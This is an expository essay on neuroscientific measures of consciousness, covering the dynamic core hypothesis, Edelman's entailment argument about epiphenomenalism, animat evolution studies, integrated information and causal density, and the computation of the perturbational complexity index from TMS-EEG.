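The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex, but Tononi (2005) points out in *Consciousness, information integration, and the brain* that it does not contribute to the different kinds of conscious experience the way areas of cortex do. A theory that tied consciousness to the number of neurons would wrongly predict that the cerebellum contributes more.

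Tononi and Edelman attributed the difference to wiring. The cerebellum consists largely of small modules that process their inputs in parallel and interact little. The basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select actions, receive signals from the cortex and return them through the thalamus in largely separate loops. Like the camera chip, both have many possible states but little integration. Seth cites simulations by Sporns and colleagues in which wiring like that of the thalamocortical system produced high C_N, while wiring like that of the cerebellum or basal ganglia did not.

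These structures can still affect what a person experiences. Edelman and colleagues suggest that both send attentional signals that modulate activity in the core. On this view, the cerebellum can influence consciousness from outside the core, much as the retina does. This distinction is hard to test by behaviour alone, since damage to the core and damage to a structure that modulates it might both change a person's reports.

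### Predictions

From the two claims, one can derive what should happen to the core in a range of conditions:

| Condition | Expected state of the core | Expected experience |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to one specialised cortical area | That area drops out and the rest remains | One kind of content disappears |
| Cut between the hemispheres | One cluster becomes two | Two separate subjects |
| Dreamless sleep | Groups fire and pause together, with few distinct states | Absent or faint |
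| General anaesthesia | Complexity falls, whether through lost integration, lost differentiation or both | Absent |
| Generalised seizure | Integration is very strong, but there are few distinct states | Absent |
| Dreaming | Integrated and differentiated, with little input from the senses | Present |
| A skill after long practice | The groups that carry it out largely leave the core | The skill runs with little attention |

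The evidence from lesions fits the idea of a dynamic core well. Edelman and colleagues list cases in which people stayed conscious after losing the hippocampus, the cerebellum, the frontal cortex or even an entire cerebral hemisphere. But destroying the intralaminar nuclei, small parts of the thalamus that send fibres to all areas of the cortex, can end consciousness permanently. A widely spread core could survive the loss of many of its members, but perhaps not the loss of a structure that connects with them all.

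However, most of these cases were known long before 1998. The operations on the frontal cortex and the hemispheres date from the 1940s and 1950s, so the hypothesis fits them but did not predict them. The loss of consciousness in deep sleep and seizures was also well known. The hypothesis's risky prediction was that one quantity would fall in all the unconscious states, including those with vigorous brain activity, and stay high in dreams. Researchers later tested this in people, mostly with measures other than C_N.

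The prediction about skills also has some support. In a brain-imaging study described by Seth, people learned a sequence of movements, and activity was widespread in the cortex early in learning but mostly below the cortex later. But experts remain conscious while they perform, usually of sights and bodily sensations, so some of a skill's content evidently remains in the core after the skill becomes automatic.

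### The entailment argument

Edelman also had to explain why evolution would produce a brain with experiences. He denied that experience itself causes behaviour. Edelman (2003), in *Naturalizing consciousness*, used the label C′ for the neural activity of the core and C for the experience that goes with it. With two assumptions that he left largely implicit spelled out, his argument runs as follows:

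1. Experience (C) arises from reentrant activity in the dynamic core (C′).
2. Only physical events, such as the firing of neurons, cause other physical events.
3. Therefore C′ causes our actions and further C′ events, and C causes neither.
4. C′ entails C. Whenever a brain is in a particular C′ state, the matching experience occurs, and nothing further has to produce it.
5. C′ enables an animal to make an enormous number of discriminations and to plan with them, so natural selection favoured the neural structures that generate it.
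6. Therefore evolution also produced experience, because the structures that it favoured entail experience.

Edelman compared this relation to the one between haemoglobin and its spectrum. The structure of the haemoglobin molecule determines which wavelengths of light it absorbs, and hence the red colour of blood. Any molecule with the same structure in the same surroundings must have the same spectrum. Evolution favoured haemoglobin because it carries oxygen, and its colour is a by-product.

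The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Physicists can explain the spectrum of haemoglobin from its structure, at least in principle, but nobody can yet derive an experience from a description of neural activity. Edelman replied that it is unreasonable to expect a theory of consciousness to deliver "the redness of red", since a theory of hurricanes is not a hurricane. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects a description to cause the experience it describes. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know why this activity entails any experience at all, because meteorologists can use a theory of hurricanes to work out that a hurricane will blow down houses.

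### Whether the argument escapes epiphenomenalism

Epiphenomenalism is the view that experience exists but has no effects. Thomas Huxley compared consciousness in animals to the steam whistle of a locomotive, which accompanies the engine's work without influencing it. Seth distinguishes a metaphysical version of the view, in which consciousness has no causal powers, from a biological version, in which it may have effects but those effects never helped conscious organisms to reproduce. The thud of a beating heart illustrates the biological version, because a doctor can hear it but it probably had nothing to do with why hearts evolved.

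University at Buffalo's *Edelman (2003) quotes* (2009) reproduces a passage in which Edelman notes that some philosophers recoiled from his view as another version of epiphenomenalism, or even dualism. He replied that C is neither meaningless nor unnecessary, because C states are "informational even if not causal". They are the discriminations that C′ activity entails. He argued that people also need them to communicate, because although C′ produces our speech, as it produces everything we do, we conduct our conversations in terms of C.

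This reply answers the charge of dualism better than the charge of epiphenomenalism. If C′ entails C, experience is not a separate substance that a brain might lack, so a creature with a conscious person's brain activity but no experience would be impossible. But a property can be inseparable from its basis and still have no effects. Calling C informational does not help, because C′ accounts for any use the brain makes of a discrimination. Neurons could use information in C only if C affected them, which Edelman's third step rules out.

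The haemoglobin comparison supports only the weaker view, biological epiphenomenalism, because a molecule's spectrum does have effects. Haemoglobin warms slightly when it absorbs light, and the colour of blood can alert another animal to an injury. Seth gives the colour of blood as an example of a feature that natural selection probably did not drive, though it may be useful now. Edelman and colleagues, however, wrote in 2011 that "consciousness itself is not causal", which, taken literally, is metaphysical epiphenomenalism.

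Their 2011 paper is not entirely consistent on this point. It describes a conscious individual as responding to a "causal illusion", but then accepts talk of experiences as causes so long as the illusory sense of conscious causation results in adaptive responses. If that sense is an experience, then an experience has an effect after all, and if it is neural activity, no illusion has affected anything. Conscious Entities' *a unified theory of consciousness* (2011), a critique on a philosophy blog, finds the causal status of consciousness in the paper unclear. It suggests that consciousness might be like billows on the sea, which explain nothing beyond the movement of the water, or like the fact that a table is a genuine Hepplewhite, which does not help it hold up cups but may be why someone pays a lot for it. The blog's author thought the paper leaned towards the first view.

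One way to avoid the problem is to say that C and C′ are the same thing under two descriptions, so that experience would cause whatever the neural activity causes. *Mental causation*, a 2024 paper, does this with a different physical basis, identifying sensations with particular waveforms in an electromagnetic field, which have observable effects on matter. Edelman could have identified experience with core activity in the same way, but he would have had to give up the claim that C is not causal. He would also have faced the philosopher David Chalmers's objection, reported by Seth, that defining consciousness as discrimination or integration makes the problem disappear without solving it.

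Two papers from 2026 reject the idea that experience has no causal effects. *The causal efficacy of consciousness* analyses the neural events before, during and after a pain. It concludes that the felt quality of the pain helps to initiate and shape the brain's later processing of it, though only in conjunction with neural circuits. Part of its case is that the later processing would not have occurred without the pain. But Edelman could accept this. If C′ entails C, the pain can be absent only if the neural activity is different, and that difference would change what follows anyway. The counterfactual therefore cannot show that the pain has an effect of its own.

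*The function(s) of consciousness revisited*, the other 2026 paper, maintains that consciousness cannot be epiphenomenal if evolution is to explain it. That seems too strong. Evolution explains the thud of the heart because it favoured hearts that pump blood, and pumping makes a noise. In Edelman's account, experience is a byproduct in the same sense. Selection favoured the core for the discriminations it made possible, and experience unavoidably came with it, so evolution could not have discarded experience and kept the same core.

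A byproduct account of consciousness doesn't explain why feelings match the behaviour they accompany. Seth observes that even if consciousness has no function, one still has to explain why pain feels bad and sex feels good. If feelings had no influence on behaviour, selection could not have corrected a mismatch between how an injury felt and what an animal did about it. Edelman's claim that experiences are discriminations explains why pain feels different from warmth, because the core distinguishes the two, but not why pain rather than warmth is unpleasant.

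This dispute matters for measures of complexity because researchers test them against people's reports of experience. If Edelman is right, these reports come from C′ and would be reliable only because C′ entails C. The measures are also computed from neural activity, so they can show which activity accompanies reports of experience, but they cannot show whether the experience contributed to the reports.

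### Experiments with evolved agents

The fifth step in Edelman's argument, that natural selection favoured the structures underlying the core, is an empirical claim, but it is hard to check in animals. Seth lists what a good case for any adaptation would require, including evidence that selection occurred, that the trait is heritable, and that organisms with it evolved from organisms without it. He notes that it is difficult even to imagine what fossil evidence of consciousness would look like. Researchers can, however, use simulations to test the narrower question of whether the complexity of an artificial agent's control network rises as evolution improves the agent's behaviour.

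In *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats* (2011), Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues evolved simple simulated creatures, or animats, to travel through a maze. Each animat had a "brain" of 12 binary units: six sensors, two motors and four internal units that could serve as memory. Probabilistic logic gates connected the units, and a genome specified the gates and their connections.

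The maze was a series of parallel walls, each with one door at a random position. While an animat stood in a doorway, one sensor indicated whether the next door lay to the right. The signal vanished once the animat moved on, so the animat had to store it to use it. The researchers ran 64 separate experiments. Each began with 300 random genomes and lasted 50,000 generations, and the animats that travelled furthest had the most offspring. To check that the animats had learned to navigate, and had not merely adapted to one maze, the researchers also tested them on ten new mazes.

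The best lineage reached 88% of the maximum score, compared with 93% for a hand-written controller, which fell short of 100% because every gate had to have some randomness. In the best lineage, memory for the door signal appeared at around generation 15,000, when all the measures the researchers tracked also changed markedly. The successful lineages found more than one solution. One that scored 74% evolved a default expectation that the next door would not be to the right, and changed it only when the signal indicated otherwise.

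The researchers then compared fitness with six measures across the 64 final lineages, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly. Integrated information had the highest correlation, at 0.94. A simpler version, which breaks the network into single units instead of searching for its weakest division, came second at 0.78. Correlations for the other four ranged from 0.34 to 0.78. These four included integration I(X) and predictive information, which is the mutual information between the sensors at one step and the motors at the next.

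The lineages fell into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group, depending mainly on whether they had evolved to use the door signal, and this split probably accounts for part of the strong correlation of 0.94 between fitness and integrated information. If every lineage in one of two equal groups scored higher on both measures than every lineage in the other, the rank correlation would be about 0.75 even with no relationship within either group. Because the observed correlation is higher, the two measures were probably also related within the groups, though less closely than 0.94 implies.

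The study is also weaker evidence about C_N than it might appear, because I(X), which Edlund and colleagues describe as an "atomic" form of the 1994 measure, can rank systems differently. Four copies of one bit have the highest integration of the five systems in the earlier table but one of the lower values of C_N. The part of the animat's brain with the most integrated information usually consisted of sensors and motors and only occasionally included the memory unit, so it was usually unlike a core that combines perception with memory. Edlund and colleagues acknowledged that networks with high integrated information were not easy to evolve and called for tests in richer environments.

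In 2013 Nikhil Joshi, Tononi and Christof Koch evolved animats in a similar maze and found that the minimum integrated information rose with fitness, though equally fit animats could differ widely above that minimum. In 2014 Larissa Albantakis and colleagues gave animats the task of catching or avoiding falling blocks, depending on the blocks' size. Integrated information increased more when the task required the animats to combine their current input with a memory of earlier inputs. Both results suggest that selection favours integration because it helps animats perform their tasks. The animats had very few units, so a network that reused each unit for several purposes had an advantage. With more units, evolution might have found a solution that worked as well with less integration.

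### Selection compared with drift

All the lineages in Edlund and colleagues' experiment began with random genomes and then underwent selection. Complexity that starts low can rise through random mutation alone, because it has more room to rise than to fall. Testing whether selection is responsible requires comparison lineages that mutate in the same way without selection.

Larry Yaeger and Sporns, one of the inventors of C_N, made this comparison in PolyWorld, a simulated world that Yaeger had built in the 1990s. Its inhabitants see, move, eat, fight and mate, and their genes determine the layout of their neural networks. Those that find enough food and mates leave descendants, and the others die out. Because the program does not score them on a task, PolyWorld is closer to natural selection than the maze is.

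In a 2008 study with Virgil Griffith, Yaeger and Sporns let one population of agents evolve normally. They then ran a second population with births and deaths at the same times, but the program chose at random which agents reproduced and which died. The genes of this second population drifted, since an agent's behaviour no longer affected its chances of surviving or reproducing. The researchers compared the neural complexity of the two populations over time.

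Complexity at first rose faster under selection than under drift. Once the agents had evolved a good enough survival strategy, selection tended to hold complexity steady, while complexity could keep rising in the drifting populations. Yaeger and colleagues concluded that evolution can select for greater complexity in some circumstances and for stable complexity in others. An increase in C_N over many generations therefore does not prove that selection favoured it, and a population under strong selection may not benefit from greater complexity.

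These experiments moderately support a limited version of Edelman's fifth step, that selection can favour more integrated wiring in small networks that need to combine several signals with memory. They provide no evidence for his first or fourth steps, that core activity gives rise to experience and entails it. Selection in the maze acted on how far an animat travelled, and an association between distance and integrated information would be the same whether or not the animats felt anything. Edlund and colleagues suggested that integrated information might remain high in a dreaming brain that does nothing, and considered it a good candidate for a measure of consciousness, but they had no independent sign of experience in an animat to check it against.

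Usefulness is a poor guide to consciousness in living animals too. Seth points out that combining signals to produce flexible behaviour is a basic function of nervous systems, present even in invertebrates such as the pond snail, whose consciousness is much in doubt. Fitness also depends on the environment, so we cannot use it to compare an elephant with an ant, as Edlund and colleagues note. A measure that tracked fitness perfectly within every niche could still fail to show which animal was more conscious, or whether either was conscious.

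## Integrated information and causal density: from correlation to causal influence

C_N can reach its maximum in a system whose parts never affect one another. Suppose two units, A and B, send each other no signals but each copy a hidden third unit, Z, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A and B always match, so they share 1 bit of mutual information. For two units, C_N is half the mutual information, which here is 0.5 bits, the maximum for two binary units. Less reliable copying lowers the score, but it can remain above zero. If each unit copies Z correctly nine times out of ten, A and B agree 82% of the time, share 0.32 bits and have a C_N of 0.16 bits.

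A recording of A and B would look the same whether A drives B or Z drives both, but an intervention can distinguish the two cases. If an experimenter sets A to 0 or 1 at random, B follows A if A drives it, but if Z drives both, B keeps copying Z and the correlation disappears. In the brain, structures beneath the cortex are a likely common source because they send signals to many cortical areas at once.

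### Effective information

Tononi and Sporns (2003), in *Measuring information integration*, turned this kind of intervention into a quantity called effective information. To find the effect of part A on part B, one replaces A's outputs with random noise, so that every pattern A could produce is equally likely. One then measures the mutual information between the noise and B's responses:

EI(A→B) = MI(A^Hmax ; B)

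A^Hmax stands for A at its maximum entropy. Neither B nor a common source can influence the noise, so any mutual information that remains must come from A's effect on B. A diagram in *Measuring information integration* shows that this effect may be direct or travel through the rest of the system. For the two units that copy Z, effective information is zero in both directions. For the pair in which A sets B, it is 1 bit from A to B and zero from B to A.

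Effective information is high if different outputs from A produce different responses in B. A strong connection is not enough, because if every output from A drove B into the same state, we could not infer A's output from B's response. Effective information also cannot exceed the maximum entropy of either part, so a small part limits it.

### Φ as the value across the weakest link

Integrated information, Φ, is the effective information across the weakest division of a system. In the version that *An information integration theory of consciousness* set out in 2004, one divides the system into two parts, A and B, and adds the effective information in both directions to get EI(A↔B). One repeats this for every possible division and looks for the one with the lowest ratio

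EI(A↔B) / min{Hmax(A), Hmax(B)}

where Hmax is a part's maximum entropy. Φ is the value of EI(A↔B) for that division, without the denominator.

In this example, four binary units form a ring, each unit copies the one before it, and we examine the effects after one step. There are three ways to divide the ring into two parts, counting rotations as the same division.

| Division | EI in both directions (bits) | Maximum entropy of the smaller part (bits) | Ratio |
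|---|---|---|---|
| 1 from 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 2 from 3, 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 3 from 2, 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Separating two neighbours from the other two gives the lowest ratio, so Φ is 2 bits. The denominator is needed because a single unit can never exchange much information. Without it, the weakest division of a large system would usually be one unit against all the others, and Φ would be small however well the system was connected. If the four units formed two pairs, with each unit copying only its partner, a division between the pairs would cut no connections and Φ would be zero.

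Tononi used the same procedure to find a system's boundaries. This involves calculating Φ for every subset of units and discarding any subset that lies inside a larger one with a higher Φ. The remaining subsets with a Φ above zero are "complexes", and in his theory each complex is a subject of experience. This method replaces the cluster index of the dynamic core hypothesis, which relied on correlation.

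One of Tononi's simulations deliberately included a common source. Two groups of eight elements, representing the two hemispheres, were connected to each other, and one "subcortical" element sent signals to all sixteen. According to *An information integration theory of consciousness*, the sixteen elements formed a complex with a Φ of 72 bits, while the larger complex that included the subcortical element had a Φ of 10 bits. When Tononi cut the connections between the hemispheres, they became two separate complexes, although both still received the common input.

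The 2004 measure, Φ, describes what a system could do, regardless of what it is doing. Tononi illustrated this with two imaginary brains. In the first, an experimenter blocks all the synapses and stimulates every neuron so that it fires exactly as it would in a conscious person's brain. The correlations would be the same as in the original brain, and so would C_N, but Φ would be zero, and the theory implies that this brain is unconscious. In the second, no neuron fires, but all of them could still respond in differentiated ways. The theory implies that this brain is conscious, perhaps of nothing going on. Few neuroscientists could accept the second conclusion on intuition alone, and no one has found a way to test it.

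Φ also depends on the scale at which one examines a system. If someone stimulated half of a brain, nothing in the other half would change within a tenth of a millisecond, so Φ would be zero on that time scale. After about 100 milliseconds, different stimuli would have had time to produce different effects. Tononi proposed using whichever scale in space and time gives the highest Φ.

### Later versions and the identity claim

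Tononi and Edelman had proposed in 1998 that a certain kind of neural process underlies consciousness. By 2004 Tononi was claiming that experience is "one and the same thing" as a system's capacity to integrate information, and is as fundamental a quantity as mass or charge. He and his colleagues kept this claim but repeatedly changed the measure, so a value of Φ means little unless one knows which version produced it. Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, made Φ depend on the state a system is in at a given moment. A 2014 version considered both the past and the future of every subset of a system, which made it much harder to compute. In the 2023 version, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, a system's value for a given division is the smaller of what it loses as a cause and what it loses as an effect. *System Integrated Information*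 explains that the smaller value is used because every part must both affect the rest of the system and be affected by it. In the opening example, Z, A and B together have a Φ of 1 bit by the 2004 definition, which counts influence in one direction, but zero by the 2023 definition, because nothing affects Z. *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, published in 2026, modifies the measure again by adding a term for differentiation.

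### Causal density

To calculate Φ as Tononi defined it in 2004, an experimenter would have to repeatedly put any chosen part of a system into any chosen state, which is possible in a simulation but not in a brain. Causal density avoids this problem by using prediction instead of intervention.

It is based on Granger causality, a statistical test that economists developed. A variable X "Granger-causes" a variable Y if X's past helps to predict Y's future better than Y's own past does, together with the past of any other recorded variables. In practice, one fits two regressions to the recording, one without X's past and one with it, and compares the variance of their errors:

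F(X→Y) = ln(error variance without X / error variance with X)

If including X halves the error variance, F is 0.69. If X adds nothing, F is zero.

*Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data* (Barrett and Seth, 2011) describes causal density as the fraction of possible directed links between elements that are statistically significant, sometimes weighted by strength. Later papers often use the average strength of all the links. Either way, the value is zero for independent elements, which cannot predict one another. It is also zero for elements that are perfect copies, because each element's past already contains all the information in the others' pasts. Causal density is therefore high only when elements influence one another but still behave differently, the combination C_N was meant to detect.

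Causal density is much easier to compute than Φ. For a system of 30 elements, it requires testing 870 directed links, whereas Φ requires finding the weakest of about 537 million ways of dividing the system in two. Causal density also avoids the problems that this search causes for Φ. Because it takes account of timing and of other recorded variables, it can rule out a common source if that source was recorded.

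An unrecorded source can still produce false links in Granger causality, the test used to calculate causal density. Suppose a signal from the source, Z, reaches region A after one time step and region B after two. B then repeats whatever A did one step earlier, so A's past predicts B perfectly. The test result is a causal link from A to B, even though changing A directly would have no effect on B. If researchers also recorded Z and included at least two steps of its history, A would add nothing to the prediction and the false link would disappear. But no method records every neuron in a human brain, so hidden sources are always possible.

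Causal density also measures the amount of causal influence in a system without showing whether that influence integrates the system. The ring of four units and the two separate pairs each have four active links out of twelve, a density of one third, but the ring has a Φ of 2 bits and the pairs have none. The links would be detectable only if each unit had some noise of its own. *An implementation of integrated information theory in resting-state fMRI* makes a similar argument about the cerebellum, which is full of causal interactions but apparently contributes little to consciousness. The study nevertheless favours causal density, along with a version of Φ from IIT, over one of the other practical measures as a guide to conscious level.

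In *Granger Causality Analysis of Steady-State Electroencephalographic Signals during Propofol-Induced Anaesthesia*, Barrett, Murphy and colleagues (2012) estimated activity in the front and back of the cingulate cortex, a region on the brain's inner surface, as people received the anaesthetic propofol. According to *Measuring the Complexity of Consciousness*, Granger causality between the two areas rose in most subjects when they lost consciousness. Stronger prediction between a pair of areas is therefore a poor sign of consciousness on its own. The result does not refute causal density as a measure of conscious level, because two areas cannot represent a whole brain.

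### Estimating Φ from recordings

Barrett and Seth also developed versions of Φ that researchers can calculate from ordinary recordings. They asked how much a system's present state reveals about its state τ steps earlier, and subtracted what the two parts reveal about their own pasts separately:

Φ = I(Xₜ₋τ ; Xₜ) − Σₖ I(Mᵏₜ₋τ ; Mᵏₜ)

Here I stands for mutual information, X is the whole system, and M¹ and M² are the two parts. As in 2004, one uses the division with the lowest normalised value. As with C_N, covariances are enough to calculate the measure if the activity is Gaussian. For non-Gaussian recordings, Barrett and Seth proposed a variant based on the errors of linear regressions. It gives the same result as the first version when the data are Gaussian.

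This changes what Φ means. The 2004 measure gives equal weight to every state a part could enter, whereas the practical version weights states by how often they actually occur. Barrett and Seth describe the practical version as a measure of a process rather than a capacity. The silent but ready brain in Tononi's thought experiment would have a high Φ by his definition, but a recording of it would contain no variation from which to calculate the practical version.

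In simulations of eight units with connections of equal strength, the results mostly matched expectations. A one-way chain had a Φ of 0.032 nats, a one-way ring 0.065 and a two-way ring 0.128. Connecting every unit weakly to every other, with the same total input per unit as in the two-way ring, gave only 0.080. Adding a few long-range shortcuts to the two-way ring made almost no difference. When Barrett and Seth used a genetic algorithm to search for wiring with a higher Φ, the best network reached 0.297 and had very uneven connections. More than a fifth of single changes to its wiring reduced Φ by at least half.

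Barrett and Seth found a more serious instability in the search for the weakest division. In one ring with shortcuts, two divisions had almost identical normalised values, 0.0213 and 0.0218, but the corresponding values of Φ were 0.127 and 0.097. With 10,000 data points, only four of ten simulated recordings gave a result near the correct value of Φ, and the rest gave results near the other. A tiny error can therefore change Φ by about a quarter. Φ can also jump when a connection's strength changes smoothly, if the change makes a different division the weakest. They concluded that this dependence on normalisation makes it hard to regard Φ as a physical quantity, which the identity claim requires it to be. An arbitrary choice in the definition could be acceptable if Φ were only a marker of consciousness, but it is difficult to see how the amount of someone's experience could depend on such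 a choice.

This version of Φ has also done badly on brain recordings. *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* found that, under anaesthesia, a whole-minus-sum Φ of this kind did not change in humans or macaques and rose in mice and marmosets. It was negative in some recordings.

### How far the measures disagree

There are many other ways to compare a whole with its parts. Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, classified them by how one divides the system, which probabilities one compares and how one measures the difference between them. These options allow 420 combinations, but he found only a handful meet some basic requirements.

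Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, tested six measures on the same simulated networks. Along with causal density and the whole-minus-sum Φ, they included:

- stochastic interaction, the extra uncertainty about the past that results from treating the parts separately;
- integrated synergy (ψ), the information about the future that only the parts together provide;
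- decoder-based Φ*, the information lost by someone who decodes the past while ignoring the links between parts;
- geometric Φ_G, the distance between the system and the most similar system without those links.

Their simplest test returns to the common-input problem. Each of two units takes 0.4 times the sum of both units' current values as its next value, plus noise. The experimenters can correlate the noise that reaches the two units, as a shared source would. For four of the measures, the formulas give these values:

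| Measure | Independent noise | Noise correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | 0.09 | −0.45 |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| Integrated synergy (ψ) | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Causal density | 0.11 | 0.02 |

*All values are in nats.*

The whole-minus-sum Φ becomes negative once the noise correlation exceeds about 0.15. The formula subtracts shared information about the past twice, and by then the units share enough of it for this to happen. Stochastic interaction has the opposite fault, rising with the shared noise much as C_N does. Φ*, integrated synergy and causal density fall towards zero, while Φ_G does not change.

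Mediano and colleagues argue that a good measure should approach zero here, because the two units are becoming copies of each other. That is reasonable for a measure of how varied and integrated the activity is. But the connections between the units do not change, and an experimenter who set one unit at random would find the same effect on the other however correlated the noise was. Φ_G therefore arguably gives the better result if the aim is to measure causal influence. The measures disagree partly because they quantify different things under the same name.

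The researchers then compared six networks of eight units, using only divisions into equal halves so that different search methods would not affect the results. The fully connected network scored lowest on all six measures. A one-way ring scored highest on four of them, and on stochastic interaction and causal density it came second to a network that Barrett and Seth had evolved for high Φ. Networks with more of the "small-world" structure often found in brains, in which most connections are local and a few are long, tended to score lower on several measures.

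In Barrett and Seth's simulations, by contrast, the two-way ring had twice the Φ of the one-way ring. This is probably because they gave every connection the same strength, so the two-way ring had twice as much coupling. Mediano and colleagues instead adjusted the networks to have the same overall coupling. As with C_N, the ranking depends on how researchers make networks comparable.

On random networks, Φ*, ψ, Φ_G and causal density were all highest when the average correlation between units was intermediate, as expected of measures that combine integration with differentiation. But no two measures agreed consistently across all the tests. Mediano and colleagues considered Φ*, ψ and causal density the most promising and described the whole-minus-sum Φ as erratic. They tested only linear Gaussian systems, so the rankings might change for neurons that fire in bursts. Their simulations did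 not include the Φ of IIT, and their results give little reason to treat any of these measures as an approximation to it.

### What perturbation adds

All the practical measures depend on what the system does during the recording, a limit that better statistics cannot remove. Suppose B copies A, but A remains at 0 throughout. Neither unit varies, so their mutual information is zero and no regression can detect the link. If an experimenter sets A to 0 and 1 at random, B follows, and the effective information is 1 bit. Perturbation can thus reveal idle connections, as well as identify correlations that come from a shared source.

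Perturbing a system can also show that it has lost its variety of responses. *An information integration theory of consciousness* describes computer simulations of the visual thalamocortical system in which different stimuli produced different responses in waking mode. In sleeping mode, the wiring was the same, but the whole network fell into the same firing or silent state whatever the stimulus. Average firing rates in deep sleep are similar to those in quiet wakefulness, so the amount of activity alone would not reveal this change. Tononi noted in 2004 that researchers were already using magnetic stimulation with EEG to look for such differences in sleeping people.

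This reasoning inspired PCI, which grew out of those experiments, but PCI does not compute Φ. Calculating effective information requires imposing every possible pattern of activity on one part of the system, whereas a magnetic pulse disturbs one patch of cortex in one way. PCI also involves no search for the weakest division. The common-input problem remains in a milder form, since two distant areas may both respond only because the stimulated patch drives both. A complex response is good evidence that the stimulated patch has widespread and varied effects, but not that all the responding areas influence one another.

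## The perturbational complexity index: how it is computed and calibrated

In *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep*, Massimini, Ferrarelli and colleagues (2005) reported one of the sleep experiments that led to PCI. They tested whether areas of the sleeping cortex still influence one another by combining transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) with EEG, a method called TMS-EEG. A coil held against the head delivered a brief magnetic pulse to the premotor area, which helps to prepare movements. The pulse made the neurons beneath the coil fire, and EEG recorded the brain's response.

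When people were quietly awake, the stimulated area responded after about 15 milliseconds, and a sequence of waves then moved to connected areas several centimetres away. In non-REM sleep, the first response was stronger, but it died out quickly and did not travel beyond the stimulated site. Sleep had therefore stopped the response from spreading without making the cortex harder to excite.

The distance a response travels is not enough to tell sleep from wakefulness, though. When the same group gave sleeping people stronger pulses, the pulses set off a large slow wave, like those of natural deep sleep, which spread across much of the cortex as responses do in people who are awake. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, proposed PCI as an index that would be low for both the local response and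 this widespread one.

### From magnetic pulse to binary matrix

The coil carries a current of about 5,000 amperes for a few hundred microseconds. The resulting magnetic field passes through the skull and induces an electric field in the tissue below. Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, an international expert review, that the field from a typical coil falls to half its strength within 1.2 to 1.4 centimetres of the cortical surface. A navigation system tracks the coil and the head so that every pulse reaches the same spot.

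The brain's response to a single pulse is mixed with a great deal of unrelated activity, so researchers repeat the pulse, usually more than 100 times, line up the recordings by the moment of stimulation and average them. The unrelated activity is positive after some pulses and negative after others, so it tends to cancel out. Averaging reduces random noise by a factor equal to the square root of the number of pulses, so 150 pulses reduce it about twelvefold.

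The average describes voltages at the scalp, where each electrode picks up a mixture of signals from many parts of the brain. The next step is to estimate which currents in the cortex produced those voltages. Casali and colleagues modelled the head as nested spheres and used the voltages at 60 electrodes to calculate the current at thousands of points on the cortex, called sources. Many patterns of current would fit the same recording, so they chose the one with the least current overall, after a correction to avoid favouring sources near the scalp.

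They then separated the response from the remaining background using a bootstrap, a statistical procedure that resamples the recording from before the pulse many times to set a threshold for how large a current can arise by chance. A source gets a 1 at each time step when its current exceeds that threshold and a 0 otherwise. The resulting matrix has one row for each source and one column for each time step, and covers roughly the first 300 milliseconds after the pulse. It shows where and when the pulse had a detectable effect, but not how large the effect was.

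### Counting patterns

Lempel–Ziv complexity measures how compressible a sequence is. Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv introduced it in 1976, and ordinary file compression uses a closely related procedure. One reads the sequence from left to right and divides it into patterns. The first digit is the first pattern. Each later pattern continues as long as it copies a stretch that began earlier in the sequence, and ends with the first digit that breaks the copy. If the sequence ends mid-copy, the remainder counts as the last pattern.

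| Sequence | Division into patterns | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 0000000000000000 | 0 · 000000000000000 | 2 |
| 0101010101010101 | 0 · 1 · 01010101010101 | 3 |
| 0001101001000101 | 0 · 001 · 10 · 100 · 1000 · 101 | 6 |

In the first sequence, everything after the opening 0 copies what came before. In the second, both digits have appeared after two steps, and the rest repeats them. The third is less regular. After the opening 0, the next two zeros are copies, but the 1 is new, which makes the pattern 001. The digit 1 has now occurred but 10 has not, so 10 is the next pattern. The same rule then gives 100, because 10 has occurred but 100 has not, and then 1000, because 100 has occurred but 1000 has not. The final 101 copies the fifth to seventh digits, but it still counts as a pattern because the sequence ends there.

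If the first two sequences were a million digits long, their counts would still be 2 and 3. An irregular sequence keeps producing new patterns as it grows.

To apply the count to a matrix, researchers write out its entries in a fixed order. Suppose there are four sources and four time steps, and they write all four sources at the first step, then all four at the second, and so on. The alternating sequence then describes a response in which two sources are always active and the other two never are. In the third sequence, a different set of sources is active at every step (0001, 1010, 0100, 0101). The order affects the count, so researchers must use the same order to compare values. Casali and colleagues sorted the sources by their total activity.

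The Lempel–Ziv procedure has several later versions, which give different counts. For an alternating sequence of 16 digits, the program in *Short study of the Lempel-Ziv complexity*, a public notebook, counts seven patterns, while the 1976 rule counts three. If two papers report Lempel–Ziv complexity without naming the version, their values may therefore not be comparable.

### Normalisation

Longer sequences contain more patterns, and so do sequences with a more even mixture of zeros and ones. PCI corrects for both:

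PCI = c · log₂(L) / (L · H)

Here c is the number of patterns and L is the number of entries in the matrix. H is the entropy of a single entry, worked out from p, the share of entries that are 1:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For a long random sequence with the same share of ones, the number of patterns approaches L · H / log₂(L). PCI is the number of patterns found divided by this value, so it approaches 0 for a long, perfectly regular sequence and 1 for a random one. *Assessing the state of consciousness for individual patients using complex, statistical stimuli* applied the same correction to EEG recorded while patients heard sounds. It checked the correction on random strings with different shares of ones and obtained a value of 1.

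For example, a matrix of 3,000 sources and 100 time steps has 300,000 entries, which is L. If a fifth of the entries are 1, H is 0.72, and a random matrix of this kind would contain about 11,900 patterns. A PCI of 0.55, typical of an awake person, would correspond to about 6,500 patterns, and a PCI of 0.23, typical of deep anaesthesia, to about 2,700.

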